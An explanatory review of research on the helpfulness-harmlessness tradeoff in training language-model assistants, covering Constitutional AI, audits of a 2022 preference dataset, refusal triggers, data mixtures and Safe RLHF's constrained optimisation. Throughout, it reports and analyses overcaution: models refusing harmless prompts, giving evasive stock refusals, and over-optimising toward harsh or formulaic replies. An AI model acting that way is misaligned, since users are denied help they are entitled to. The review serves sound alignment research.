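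Finally, the researchers combined the 182,831 AI-labelled harmlessness comparisons with 135,296 human-labelled helpfulness comparisons. They trained one reward model on the mixture and used it to train the policy with reinforcement learning.

### Reading the plot

The main plot in *Constitutional AI* compares four assistants during reinforcement learning. Two were trained with human feedback, one for helpfulness only and the other for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The other two learned harmlessness from AI feedback, one with chain-of-thought and one without. At a given helpfulness Elo, the two trained with AI feedback had higher harmlessness Elo than the two trained with human feedback.

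There are signs that some of the tradeoff remained. The chain-of-thought assistant seemed slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than its sibling, though this difference may be due to chance. Crowdworkers made 10,274 helpfulness comparisons and 8,135 harmlessness comparisons across 24 snapshots of the models. If these were spread evenly, each snapshot's rating would have a standard error of at least 12 or 13 Elo points, so a gap of less than about 35 points between two snapshots could easily be noise.

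The researchers scored each round of revision with reward models trained on human labels. Harmlessness scores rose with every revision, while scores from the helpfulness-only reward model fell. But all the prompts in this test were attempts to provoke harm, and a helpfulness-only reward model tends to favour compliance whatever the request, so an assistant should lose points when it stops explaining how to rob a shop. The drop in helpfulness scores is therefore weak evidence of whether revision makes an assistant less useful for ordinary requests.

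The harmlessness Elo of the human-feedback assistant trained for both aims fell late in training, probably more because raters disliked its increasingly evasive replies than because it became more harmful. The researchers suspected this, and a separate measure supports them. In earlier experiments, workers had tried to make a model produce something harmful and rated their success from 0 to 4. The researchers trained a language model to predict these ratings. On 64 new prompts, with 256 responses to each, the predicted harm from this assistant fell throughout training, although the researchers caution that workers may have graded differently.

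### Did the method move the frontier?

The raters' dislike of evasion came from the new instruction to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. Other conditions had also changed since Anthropic's first paper in April:

| | April: human feedback, both aims | December: human feedback, both aims | December: AI feedback for harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness labels | Red-teamers' choices | Red-teamers' choices from the same period | Feedback model's choices, guided by principles |
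| Model before reinforcement learning | Context-distilled model | Newer pretrained model | Newer pretrained model, trained on revisions |
| Raters in the final tests | Mostly from MTurk and Upwork | From Surge AI | From Surge AI |
| Rule for harmlessness tests | Prefer the less harmful response | Same, but prefer the less evasive if equally harmless | Same, but prefer the less evasive if equally harmless |

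A context-distilled model is trained to behave as if it had a long prompt with instructions for good conduct. The company recruited its raters through the three platforms named in the table.

A hypothetical example shows how much the December rule could matter. Two assistants never write anything harmful, but one gives a stock refusal to 30% of prompts while the other always engages. Raters who judge only harm have no reason to prefer either, so each wins about half the time. Under the December rule, the engaging assistant wins all of that 30% and half of the rest, or 65% in total. That gives it a lead of about 108 Elo points in harmlessness, even though the two assistants are equally harmless.

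Ratings in the two papers are therefore not comparable. The researchers report that the new rule generally raised the helpful-only assistant's harmlessness score and lowered the score of the assistant trained for both aims. The smaller gap between them in December therefore does not show that the underlying conflict had eased.

Comparisons within the December paper are more reliable because the same raters judged all four assistants under the same rules, and the assistants' reinforcement learning used the same prompts. The finding that AI feedback produced a less harmful assistant than helpfulness training alone seems sound. The new rule only breaks ties, so it would not affect a choice between instructions for making anthrax and an explained refusal. The predicted harm ratings also support this finding, since they rose during training for the helpful-only assistant and fell for those trained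 with AI feedback.

The comparison with the human-feedback assistant trained for both aims is harder to interpret. Its reward model was trained on labels that favoured evasive replies, but the raters then penalised the assistant for evading. Part of the AI-feedback assistants' lead in harmlessness must come from their training on principles much closer to the raters' new rule. The size of that part depends on how often both replies were equally harmless, which cannot be determined from the Elo scores.

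This doesn't make the improvement illusory. When asked about the best career path for a woman, the assistant trained with human feedback said it could not respond, while the one trained with AI feedback recommended any career that suits her interests and skills. The refusal prevents no harm, so users are better off with an answer. The method moved the measured frontier outward if harmlessness includes explaining a refusal, but the plot doesn't show whether it did if harmlessness means only the absence of harm.

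We also can't tell whether AI labels did better because a machine produced them. On 438 test comparisons of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the feedback models approached but did not match the accuracy of reward models trained on human labels. This suggests that the benefit came less from better judgement than from a better standard, the revised answers and probably a larger share of harmlessness data. Training an assistant on new human labels collected under the December instructions would have helped to separate these causes, but the researchers did not do this.

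The new labels did not stop over-optimization either. With too much training, assistants became overly harsh towards users or added stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most replies to red-team prompts. The researchers thought that rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction helped, but they judged this by reading samples.

### What was in the 2022 dataset

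Anthropic released its 2022 comparisons, and many other developers trained on them. Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of the conversations that red-teamers had implicitly marked as less harmful. The assistant refused for safety reasons, or explained the harm and offered advice, in only 11.8% of them. In another 44.5%, it was harmless because it failed at the task, for instance by repeating the question or writing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful and were preferred only because the alternative was worse.

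These figures come from the auditors' own single reading of each conversation, so the exact shares are uncertain. They still point to a problem that relabelling cannot solve. If both responses are harmful, neither choice gives the model a good reply to learn from. The 2022 dataset lacked good candidate responses as well as good labels, and *Constitutional AI* supplied both by having a model rewrite its answers.

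The effect of bad candidate responses depends on the training method. A reward model learns only from differences between scores, so it can learn something useful from a pair in which a harmful response is preferred to a worse one. Chehbouni and colleagues used a common recipe for DPO, which begins by training the model to imitate the preferred responses, including the harmful and nonsensical ones.

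They applied this recipe to three older models with 0.8 to 2.8 billion parameters, chosen because the models had not had extensive safety training. After training on the helpfulness data alone, all three refused fewer than 2% of prompts in XSTest, whether harmful or harmless. After training on the full dataset, they refused 44% to 63% of the harmful prompts and 16% to 34% of the harmless ones. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of the replies from one model, GPT-2 large, up from 0.1%. Some of these replies apologised for not understanding the question, as many of the preferred responses had.

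Chehbouni and colleagues also tried removing every comparison whose prompt mentioned an identity group. GPT-2 large then refused 23% of harmless prompts instead of 34%, but its refusals of harmful prompts also fell, from 61% to 49%. For this model, deleting data seems to have traded some harmlessness for helpfulness more than it improved the tradeoff. Before the filtering, the model refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans, compared with 20% of those that used the word "older".

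*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the dataset's labels are wrong, close to the 37% of cases in which Anthropic's researchers disagreed with the workers. If the errors were random, even a perfect judge could match only 61% of the labels. Yet reward models trained on this dataset match more than 70% of labels they have not seen. Either the estimate is too high or many of the supposed errors are consistent choices that a model can learn to predict, such as favouring stock refusals.

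*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used the language model GPT-4o-mini to look for pairs in which the preferred response was safe and the rejected one unsafe. Only 8% of 49,388 pairs qualified, mainly because 87% of the rejected responses were safe. GPT-4o-mini rated 6.6% of preferred responses unsafe, compared with the auditors' 43.7%. The most likely reason for the gap is that the paper's sample included helpfulness comparisons, where the losing response is usually less useful rather than more dangerous. The losing response is sometimes a refusal, so a developer who treats the whole dataset as safety data will sometimes teach a model that refusing is worse.

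In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) found that the labels penalised both harmful compliance and evasion. They trained a small network to find recurring differences between paired responses, then estimated how each difference affected a response's chance of winning, with length held constant. Going along with a violent or illegal request lowered that chance by 14 percentage points, and so did expressing uncertainty or deflecting a question. The dataset therefore doesn't reward evasion everywhere, but a model that doesn't learn when each penalty applies is likely to evade questions it should answer.

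Chehbouni and colleagues also surveyed 100 prominent papers that cite the 2022 work. Half of them described the tradeoff, or the alignment tax, as a consequence of making models safer. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that it comes largely from oversimplified objectives and poor data. Their findings make that plausible for this dataset, but they did not train a model on corrected labels to see how much of the tradeoff would go away.

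### Changing the labels and nothing else

The cleanest way to measure the effect of labels is to keep the prompts and responses fixed and change only which response is marked as preferred. Many labelling studies change more. In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) objected that drawing principles at random, as Anthropic had done, can apply an irrelevant rule to a pair of responses. They trained a model to select the five rules, out of 100, that best separate the two responses and fit the topic. Their reward model had the highest safety score on a leaderboard of more than 160 models, but they also built a new dataset, so the score does not isolate the effect of the labels.

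*RLTHF* (2025) kept the pairs from Anthropic's dataset but changed some of the labels. It trained a reward model on all the labels, then reversed the 25% that conflicted with the model's predictions. DPO on the corrected labels gave a better win rate against the starting model than DPO on the originals. This method reverses labels that don't fit the general pattern, so it would leave a consistent bias towards evasive answers in place. A single win rate also can't show whether the gain was in helpfulness, harmlessness or both.

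Movva and colleagues studied votes from LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots, and found that refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Users often preferred a toxic answer to a proper refusal. To correct this bias, the researchers reversed up to 1,000 of the labels where the pattern was strongest and trained a reward model with 3 billion parameters. Its accuracy on safety tests rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and its accuracy on other skills, such as mathematics and following instructions, did not change detectably.

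This test shows that a small number of bad labels can do a lot of damage, and that they can be corrected without reducing general ability. But it tested only a reward model, and no assistant was trained against it. We also can't tell from mathematics and instruction-following scores whether the reward model had started to favour refusing harmless requests.

Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, trained assistants and measured how often they refused harmful and harmless prompts. A model first wrote candidate responses under instructions to be direct, cautious or strongly restrictive, so that the labeller had real alternatives to choose between. The language model Llama 3.3 then labelled the pairs in two ways. In one, it gave each response a verdict, such as "justified refusal" or "harmful compliance". In the other, it only answered simple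 questions, such as whether the prompt asked for a method and whether the response refused, and eight fixed rules turned the answers into a verdict. Both methods used the same ranking of verdicts.

The two methods agreed on 350 of 443 pairs and disagreed on the other 93. Lyu and Rahmani trained Google's Gemma 4 12B with DPO on each set of labels, five times per set. They then counted refusals on 1,319 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and on 655 toxic prompts:

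| Labels | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| From the judge | 45.6% | 84.8% |
| From the rules | 40.5% | 85.0% |

The rule-based labels cut over-refusal by 5.1 points (95% interval 4.7 to 5.5), and the difference on toxic prompts was within the noise. We would expect this pattern if the judge's labels had been keeping the model from reaching the best attainable tradeoff, because one score improved and the other did not measurably worsen.

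The comparison has several limitations. The researchers designed it after seeing the results of their main experiment, and they chose the pairs using the rule-based labeller, which may have favoured that labeller. Their intervals cover variation between training runs but not the choice of test prompts. They detected refusals by looking for set phrases near the start of each reply, so they did not measure whether the other replies were helpful or harmful. About 70% of the rule-trained model's replies to harmless prompts reached the length limit, so they may have been incomplete.

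The gain was also modest. Using the rules instead of the judge's labels cut over-refusals by about a ninth, and the model still refused two in five harmless prompts. The experiment used only 443 pairs and a model that Google had already trained as an assistant, so it may understate what better labels could do from the start of training.

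## How much depends on the prompts used in training?

Better labels can't teach a model about kinds of request that are missing from its training data. Developers also have to decide how many harmful prompts to train on and which harmless prompts to mix with them. Adding harmful prompts mostly makes a model more cautious, including toward some harmless requests. Choosing harmless prompts that closely resemble the harmful ones seems to help more, but it is unclear from the experiments how much.

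### Two experiments from 2023

Meta trained separate reward models for safety and helpfulness. It trained the safety model mainly on responses to risky prompts, with 10% helpfulness data mixed in, which improved the model's accuracy when both responses in a comparison were safe. *Llama 2* reports that the safety model matched raters on 64.5% of Meta's safety comparisons and 56.2% of its helpfulness comparisons. The helpfulness model matched them on 62.8% and 63.2%, so specialising made little difference on the safety comparisons.

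The helpfulness and safety scores could still differ sharply for a single response. On a scale from 0 to 1, an explanation of how people set up Ponzi schemes scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety. A refusal to help a user sell customers cars that don't run scored 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety. During reinforcement learning, Meta used the safety score for prompts it had tagged as risky and for any response with a safety score below 0.15. It used the helpfulness score for everything else.

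Meta tested the effect of safety data by training models on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples plus 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. The average safety score rose substantially with more safety data, while the average helpfulness score stayed about the same. Meta attributed the stable helpfulness score to already having enough helpfulness data.

The average helpfulness score stayed steady even though false refusals increased. On the ordinary prompts in the helpfulness test, false refusals rose from 1 to 8 (0.006% to 0.05%), far too few to affect the average. On 210 harmless prompts that Meta chose because they look risky, false refusals rose from 15% to 27%.

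In one example, a user asked the model to play a woman who considers pineapple on pizza "an abomination", then invited her out for a slice. The model trained on half of the safety data played along and scored 0.81 for helpfulness, while the one trained on all of it objected to the word "abomination" and scored 0.04. Another user asked how "sex in a pan", a dessert, tastes. The model trained on all the safety data warned against sexual activity with a pan, but the model trained on none wrongly called the dessert a spicy Thai dish, so safety training made the answer little less helpful.

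Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, found a similar pattern with much less data, using supervised training instead of preference training. They added 100 to 2,000 harmful instructions, each with a safe answer written by GPT-3.5 (usually a refusal), to a set of 20,000 general instructions. Adding 500 to 1,000 of these safety examples was enough to make a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model much less harmful. Its scores on three general benchmarks barely changed. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model was 33% with 2,000 safety examples and 30% with none, a difference within the noise.

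With 2,000 safety examples, however, the model was overcautious on more than half of 50 prompts that resembled harmful ones but were harmless, such as a question about killing weeds. The researchers suspected that the training data contained too few prompts of this kind.

The form of the harmful prompts also mattered. Models trained on harmful questions ("How do I break into a house?") obeyed harmful instructions more often than models trained on the same requests worded as instructions. The models too often obeyed harmful requests in a different form from those in training and refused harmless requests with similar words, which suggests that they had learned to refuse partly based on wording.

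### Choosing the mixture

The best share of safety data depends on the model. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) found that an 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share than a 70-billion-parameter model to be about as safe. Balancing harmful answers against false refusals was also harder with the smaller model. This agrees with Bai and colleagues' earlier finding that large reward models handle mixed data better.

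*Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) tested the extreme case by training five models only on refusals. Three of them refused more than 80% of harmless prompts within 10 training steps, and the other two did so within 30. Adding harmless examples made the models selective again. When these examples rose from 70% to 95% of the mixture, the Arabic model ALLaM went from refusing 28.1% of harmless prompts to 17.7%, while its refusals of harmful prompts fell only from 94.7% to 92.4%. But with the 95% mixture, another Arabic model, Fanar, refused only 79.0% of harmful prompts. The training runs also differed in other ways, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the mixture.

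Other searches had different results. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) tried 15 combinations and chose 1,200 safety examples and 1,200 examples to discourage over-refusal. *DataRx* (2026) added safety data while training three models on school mathematics. Safer models generally over-refused more, but in some cases extra safety data made a model less safe, perhaps because the examples covered too few kinds of risk.

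In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a study of a small Brazilian Portuguese model, over-refusal fell as the share of general data rose to 50%, then increased at 60%. Safety had already begun to decline at 40%. Both scores apparently got worse between 50% and 60%, which we would not expect from a simple tradeoff. An earlier version of the model had refused some people who wanted to help a friend in crisis. Its developers fixed this by repeating examples of good answers to such requests, so the kind of harmless example mattered as well as the amount.

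### Words that trigger refusals

A harmful prompt usually contains harmless parts. For example, in a request for help making a video of fake customer testimonials, asking for help with a video is harmless. A model that learns to refuse the whole prompt may also learn to associate refusal with these harmless parts, which Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) call "refusal triggers" in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*.

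To extract the triggers, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training prompt, removing the harm and keeping everything else. A request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving documents legally. They kept a rewrite only if GPT-4o would answer it. GPT-4o then produced three looser versions of each trigger. The first paraphrased it, the second could drop one detail, and the third could drop any number of details. In the filing cabinet example, the third version asked only about safely obtaining documents from an office.

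They trained models on a weighted sum of two losses,

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}$$

where the first term teaches refusals of harmful prompts and the second teaches answers to harmless ones. They started from an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which refuses very little. These are the shares of harmless prompts that it refused:

| Harmless prompts | Before training | α = 0.2 | α = 1 (refusals only) |
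|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal triggers | 3.6% | 71.4% | 100% |
| Paraphrases | 3.2% | 70.6% | 100% |
| One detail dropped | 3.2% | 64.3% | 99.6% |
| Any details dropped | 2.0% | 45.4% | 96.4% |

The model refused prompts more often when they were more similar to its harmful training data. Most of the drop in refusals comes in the last row, where the prompts are also vaguer, so similarity may not be the only cause. Training only on refusals made the model refuse nearly everything, which again shows why training needs the harmless examples.

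The researchers repeated the test on Llama 2, this time training it to refuse even after it had begun a reply with a few words of agreement. At α = 0.2, it refused 67% of triggers and 32% of the loosest versions. Before this training, it already refused 22% and 3%, so the training added about 45 and 29 points, respectively. After subtracting these baseline rates, the effect of similarity is smaller but still present.

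The model's internal activations also fit this explanation. When a trained model refused an ordinary harmless prompt, its activations were more similar to those for the triggers than when it answered one. This is only a correlation, but the researchers had not built these prompts from the harmful training data.

### Matching the harmless prompts to the harmful ones

If the model refuses triggers because it has only seen them in harmful prompts, it should help to show it the same wording in prompts that it answers. Xue and colleagues trained models on 248 such examples in place of about 22,000 general instructions. The table gives the results for supervised training of the uncensored Llama 3:

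| Measure | Before safety training | With general examples | With matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user prompts refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Mathematics problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Risky-looking harmless prompts refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful prompts not refused | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The last row comes from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. According to the paper's text, refusals with matched examples fall below their level before safety training, but most of its figures, including all of those above, are still higher than that level.

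The matched examples cut refusals of ordinary prompts by 36 points but increased harmful compliance by nearly 7, so neither trained model is better on both measures. The paper compares single models, which doesn't show whether the whole tradeoff curve moved. Testing that would require training models with general examples at several values of α and checking whether any of them equaled the matched-example model on both scores.

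The model trained with general examples also seems to be a weak baseline. It refused nearly all the mathematics problems, whereas Bianchi and colleagues' models, trained with a similar number of general instructions, continued to answer ordinary requests. Part of the improvement may therefore come from poor balance in the baseline's training.

Results with reinforcement learning suggest the same. With general examples, the model refused no mathematics problems and only 6.7% of ordinary prompts, close to the 4.4% with matched examples. The gap was much larger on harmless prompts that look risky, of which the model refused 98.5% with general examples and 57.1% with matched ones. It also complied with harmful requests on SORRY-Bench much more often with matched examples (25.3%) than with general ones (8.2%).

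The best evidence that similarity matters comes from a test that used the looser rewrites as the harmless training examples. With one detail dropped, refusals of ordinary prompts rose from 21.1% to 54.6%, while harmful compliance fell from 8.0% to 3.5%. With any details dropped, the figures were 60.3% and 4.2%, both worse than with one detail dropped. All these examples came from the same harmful prompts, so differences in topic explain less here than in the comparison with general instructions.

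Like Lyu and Rahmani, the researchers detected refusals by stock phrases, so they did not measure how useful or dangerous the other answers were.

### Prompts that contain two requests

Huang and colleagues blamed the prompts when sampling more responses did not make their jointly trained model more helpful. To build pairs for DPO, they took 16, 32 or 64 responses per prompt and matched the safe one that a reward model scored highest with the unsafe one it scored lowest. If every response was safe, the lowest-scoring one served as the rejected response. The table adds their results from training on the two aims one after the other:

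| Training | Harmless answers | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.73% | 50.00% |
| Safety data only | 90.38% | 35.90% |
| Helpfulness data only | 30.00% | 68.32% |
| Both together, 16 responses | 99.52% | 54.41% |
| Both together, 32 responses | 99.61% | 53.04% |
| Both together, 64 responses | 99.42% | 54.33% |
| One after the other, 16 responses | 99.81% | 39.56% |
| One after the other, 32 responses | 97.88% | 34.40% |
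| One after the other, 64 responses | 97.50% | 46.39% |

When one aim followed the other, the win rate fell and then rose as the number of samples increased, but it never returned to the starting model's 50%.

To find the cause, the researchers examined the sampled responses. On purely harmful prompts, more than 30% received the lowest helpfulness score, 1 out of 5, no matter how many responses the model wrote. The researchers concluded that such prompts limit how helpful a safe response can be.

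That is true partly because of how helpfulness was defined. The judge was told to ignore whether an answer was illegal or dangerous, so complete instructions for a bomb could earn a 5, while a refusal would earn about a 1. On a purely harmful prompt, this scale makes safety and helpfulness nearly opposites. We also expect the share of low scores to stay about the same in a larger sample from the same model, because extra sampling should improve the best response but not the average one.

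Their alternative, MORA, gives the model prompts it can answer both safely and helpfully. It starts with harmful prompts whose responses have low average helpfulness and pairs each with a random harmless request. A language model then writes four versions of a message that combines the two requests. In one message, for example, the user complains about a parked car, asks how to get it towed illegally, and then asks about a technique used in cognitive behavioural therapy. The model should refuse the first request and answer the second.

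The model in training then answers each version eight times. The researchers discard versions for which all eight answers are safe or all are unsafe, since these provide no contrast. From the rest, they choose the version $v$ with the largest margin

$$M(v) = \max_{y\ \text{safe}} r(v,y) - \min_{y\ \text{unsafe}} r(v,y)$$

where $r$ is a reward model's score. The two responses that define this margin become the chosen and rejected answers for DPO. In the main experiments, 5,856 combined prompts replaced the purely harmful ones in the training data.

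The next table shows results for the same starting model but with helpfulness data from a different dataset, UltraFeedback, so its figures are not directly comparable with the 54% ceiling in the previous table. MO-ODPO writes the desired weights into the prompt and trains on newly sampled responses. RSDPO-W selects pairs of sampled responses with a large difference in reward.

| Training | Harmless answers | Helpfulness win rate |
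|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.73% | 50.00% |
| DPO, helpfulness data only | 38.46% | 77.23% |
| DPO, both kinds of data | 56.15% | 71.05% |
| RSDPO-W | 94.03% | 70.06% |
| MO-ODPO | 95.00% | 69.06% |
| MORA | 96.54% | 79.13% |

### Did the old frontier move?

Training on combined prompts also improved results on prompts that don't combine requests. Huang and colleagues measured helpfulness on AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions, and harmlessness on AdvBench, a set of openly harmful requests. MORA scored higher on both than the safety-only and helpfulness-only models, although it led the helpfulness-only model in helpfulness by just 1.9 points. If the gains had appeared only on combined prompts, where a model can earn credit for answering the harmless half, they would have reflected an easier task without changing the original tradeoff.

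The measured frontier on these tests therefore moved outward, but it is less clear that the prompts had been limiting it. MO-ODPO and RSDPO-W did not use combined prompts, yet their harmless rates were about 38 points above that of plain DPO, with almost the same helpfulness. Changing the training method thus removed most of the shortfall in harmlessness. MORA mainly added helpfulness, scoring 9 to 10 points higher than those two methods.

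Some of that increase may come from the responses rather than the prompts. MORA trained on fresh answers from the model itself, while the plain DPO baseline used responses from earlier work. A cleaner test would keep the same harmful and harmless requests as separate prompts, but generate and select the responses as MORA does.

One experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the prompts. The researchers started with a model already trained for helpfulness, then trained it further on 10,000 ordinary safety examples plus up to 5,000 combined prompts. As they added more combined prompts, the helpfulness win rate rose steadily to 73% and the harmless rate stayed above 97%. But adding these prompts also increased the amount of training data, and the researchers did not try adding 5,000 single-request examples instead.

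The order of training still mattered. When harmlessness was trained last, MORA reached 99.8% harmless answers and a win rate of 64.4%. When helpfulness was trained last, it reached 99.3% and 73.2%. Both win rates are below the helpfulness-only model's 77.2%, so some conflict remained when the two stages were separate.

The tests also leave out harmless prompts that look risky, the kind of prompt that caused most of the false refusals Meta found. Openly harmful requests are easy to tell apart from ordinary instructions, so a model could do well on both tests and still refuse to explain how to kill weeds. In a combined prompt, the model can refuse one part and answer the other, but it can't separate the two when a worried parent and a poisoner ask the same question.

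## Does scoring the two aims separately give a better curve?

After collecting labels and prompts, a developer still has to combine the two aims into one training signal. Many developers keep separate scores for helpfulness and harm until this step, as Meta did with Llama 2's two reward models. Separate scores make the labels more consistent and let the developer choose a balance. It is less clear that they give a better curve than a well-chosen weighted sum.

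### Two judgements of the same answer

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) had crowdworkers mark each answer as safe or unsafe after checking it for 14 categories of harm. The workers then ranked each pair of answers for helpfulness and, separately, for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed guide ranks higher than a refusal for helpfulness but lower for harmlessness.

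Anthropic collected its 2022 helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons from different conversations. Huang and colleagues point out that training on separate datasets like these gives the model no joint supervision, because no response is labeled for both aims.

The workers also agreed with each other more often when asked about each aim separately, on 69.0% of helpfulness judgements and 66.5% of safety judgements, compared with 61.7% of single overall preferences. In *Panacea*, Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024) argue for collecting a label for each aim, partly because an overall preference hides how each worker weighed the two.

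Dai and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on the helpfulness rankings. For harm they needed something else, because an ordinary reward model only ranks answers and can't tell whether either is acceptable. Their cost model $C$ also learns from the safe and unsafe labels:

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(C(x,y_1) - C(x,y_2)) + \log \sigma(s_1 C(x,y_1)) + \log \sigma(s_2 C(x,y_2))\big]$$

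Here $y_1$ is the more harmful answer, and $s$ is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term gives the more harmful answer a higher cost. The other two push the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. A model trained only on the harm rankings matched 55.4% of the safety labels, little better than guessing, while the cost model from the first round of training matched 95.6%.

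### A limit on average harm

Ideally, training would maximise the reward while keeping the cost of every response at or below zero. As *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains, this is hard to do with a neural network because the limit applies to every possible response. Safe RLHF and many later methods limit the average cost instead:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] \le b$$

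The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable strength $\lambda$:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] - b\big)$$

Training alternates between two updates. The policy takes a step towards a higher value of reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, and then $\lambda$ changes according to

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha \lambda_k \,(\bar{C} - b)$$

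where $\bar{C}$ is a moving average of recent costs. While the average cost exceeds its limit, $\lambda$ rises and harm becomes more expensive. Once the average falls below the limit, $\lambda$ falls too, and the policy can go back to improving helpfulness. The changes are gradual. In the first round $\alpha$ was 0.01, so with $\lambda$ at 1 and an average cost 2 points over the limit, $\lambda$ would rise by about 2% in one step.

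At any given moment, the Lagrangian objective is the familiar weighted sum, with a weight of $1/(1+\lambda)$ on helpfulness. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) shows that, for a fixed $\lambda$, the best policy has the same form as in ordinary RLHF, with reward minus $\lambda$ times cost in place of the reward. Finding the best policy under the limit therefore reduces to finding the right $\lambda$. In theory, a developer who guessed that value and kept it fixed from the start would end up with the same policy. The Lagrangian method removes the need to guess, but it does not reach any point on the frontier that a fixed weight could not.

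### How the balance changes the answer

Suppose a model can answer a risky question in three ways:

| Answer | Reward | Cost | Reward − λ × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 3 | 1 | 3 − λ |
| Safe partial answer | 2 | −1 | 2 + λ |
| Refusal | 0 | −2 | 2λ |

The partial answer scores highest when $\lambda$ is between 0.5 and 2, so the developer has a wide range of acceptable settings. The full answer scores highest below that range, and the refusal above it.

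Without the partial answer, the best choice jumps from the full answer to the refusal at $\lambda = 1$. The penalty for moving away from the starting model smooths this jump, but only slightly if it is weak. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a starting model that gives either answer half the time, the trained policy would give the full answer 95% of the time at $\lambda = 0.9$ and 5% of the time at $\lambda = 1.1$. So a developer whose model has no good partial answers could see a steep tradeoff that no setting of $\lambda$ avoids. Better labels and prompts can add the missing answer, which no new way of weighing the scores can do.

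A sharp switch may also make training unstable. If $\lambda$ rises above 1, the policy starts refusing, the average cost drops, $\lambda$ falls back and the policy starts answering again. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) treats instability as a weakness of simple alternating updates. It proposes "optimistic" steps for both the policy and $\lambda$, which roughly means using the last change to anticipate the next one.

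The example also shows that limiting only the average cost can still allow harmful answers. With a limit of zero, the policy with the highest reward gives the full answer half the time and the partial answer the other half. Its average cost is exactly zero and its average reward is 2.5, but half of its answers are harmful. With a limit of −1, the best policy always gives the partial answer. Dai and colleagues used the limit to control how likely harmful responses were, tightening it from 0 in the first round to −3 in the second and third.

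### What Safe RLHF achieved

The researchers began with Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's first LLaMA model trained to follow instructions but given little safety training. They put it through three rounds of data collection and training. Before the second and third rounds, they attacked the current model and added the prompts that exposed its weaknesses to the data.

Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca's responses to the test prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Its Elo scores also rose on both aims:

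| Judge | Gain in helpfulness | Gain in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 364 | 238 |
| GPT-4 | 245 | 268 |

A lead of 364 points corresponds to winning about 89% of comparisons, and 238 points to about 80%.

These gains are large but weak evidence about the frontier, because a model that gives harmful answers half the time probably starts far inside it. Each round also brought new prompts and labels, so the gains can't all be attributed to the separate scores. Progress was also uneven. When asked about the ideal murder weapon, the first round's model declined to answer but then discussed which knives and guns would suit. The researchers saw such replies as an intermediate state on the way to being both helpful and harmless.

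Their comparison with fixed weights is more informative. They trained models on $R - \nu C$ with $\nu$ set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, and measured how often each beat Alpaca on each aim. When $\nu$ was 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, the models improved on one aim at the expense of the other. When it was 1 or 2, they were better balanced but still improved less than the Safe RLHF model.

This result is surprising if the right fixed weight should do just as well. The seven fixed weights tested may have been too widely spaced to include the best one. Alternatively, a changing $\lambda$ may help an imperfect optimiser by penalising harm heavily early in training, then reducing the penalty before the policy becomes overcautious. The researchers favour the second explanation, which fits Bai and colleagues' finding that assistants can over-optimise for harmlessness. Testing more closely spaced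 fixed weights would help decide between the two.

In another experiment, the researchers tested the labels by having workers give a single overall preference for the first round's responses, then training a model on those labels with ordinary RLHF. Helpfulness improved notably, but harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. This suggests that separate scoring is more useful than one blended label, but the training method also changed, so the difference may not be due to the labels alone.

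### Tracing a whole frontier

Safe RLHF produces one model for each limit, but plotting a frontier requires many models. It also has to train a reward model, a cost model and the assistant, which takes a lot of memory and computation. Researchers have looked for methods that use fewer resources to produce models with many different balances of helpfulness and harmlessness.

The obvious way to trace the frontier is to train a new model at each setting of a weighted sum. This is expensive and can miss models where the frontier dents inward, a problem Lee and colleagues discuss. Suppose the safe partial answer to the risky question had a reward of only 0.5. At $\lambda = 1$ it would score 1.5, while the full answer and the refusal would both score 2, and no other $\lambda$ would give it the highest score. A policy that gave the full answer a third of the time and refused otherwise would have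 the same average cost as the partial answer, −1, and a higher average reward, 1. Some developers would still prefer a dull, safe answer every time to a harmful one a third of the time, but a weighted sum of averages can't express that preference.

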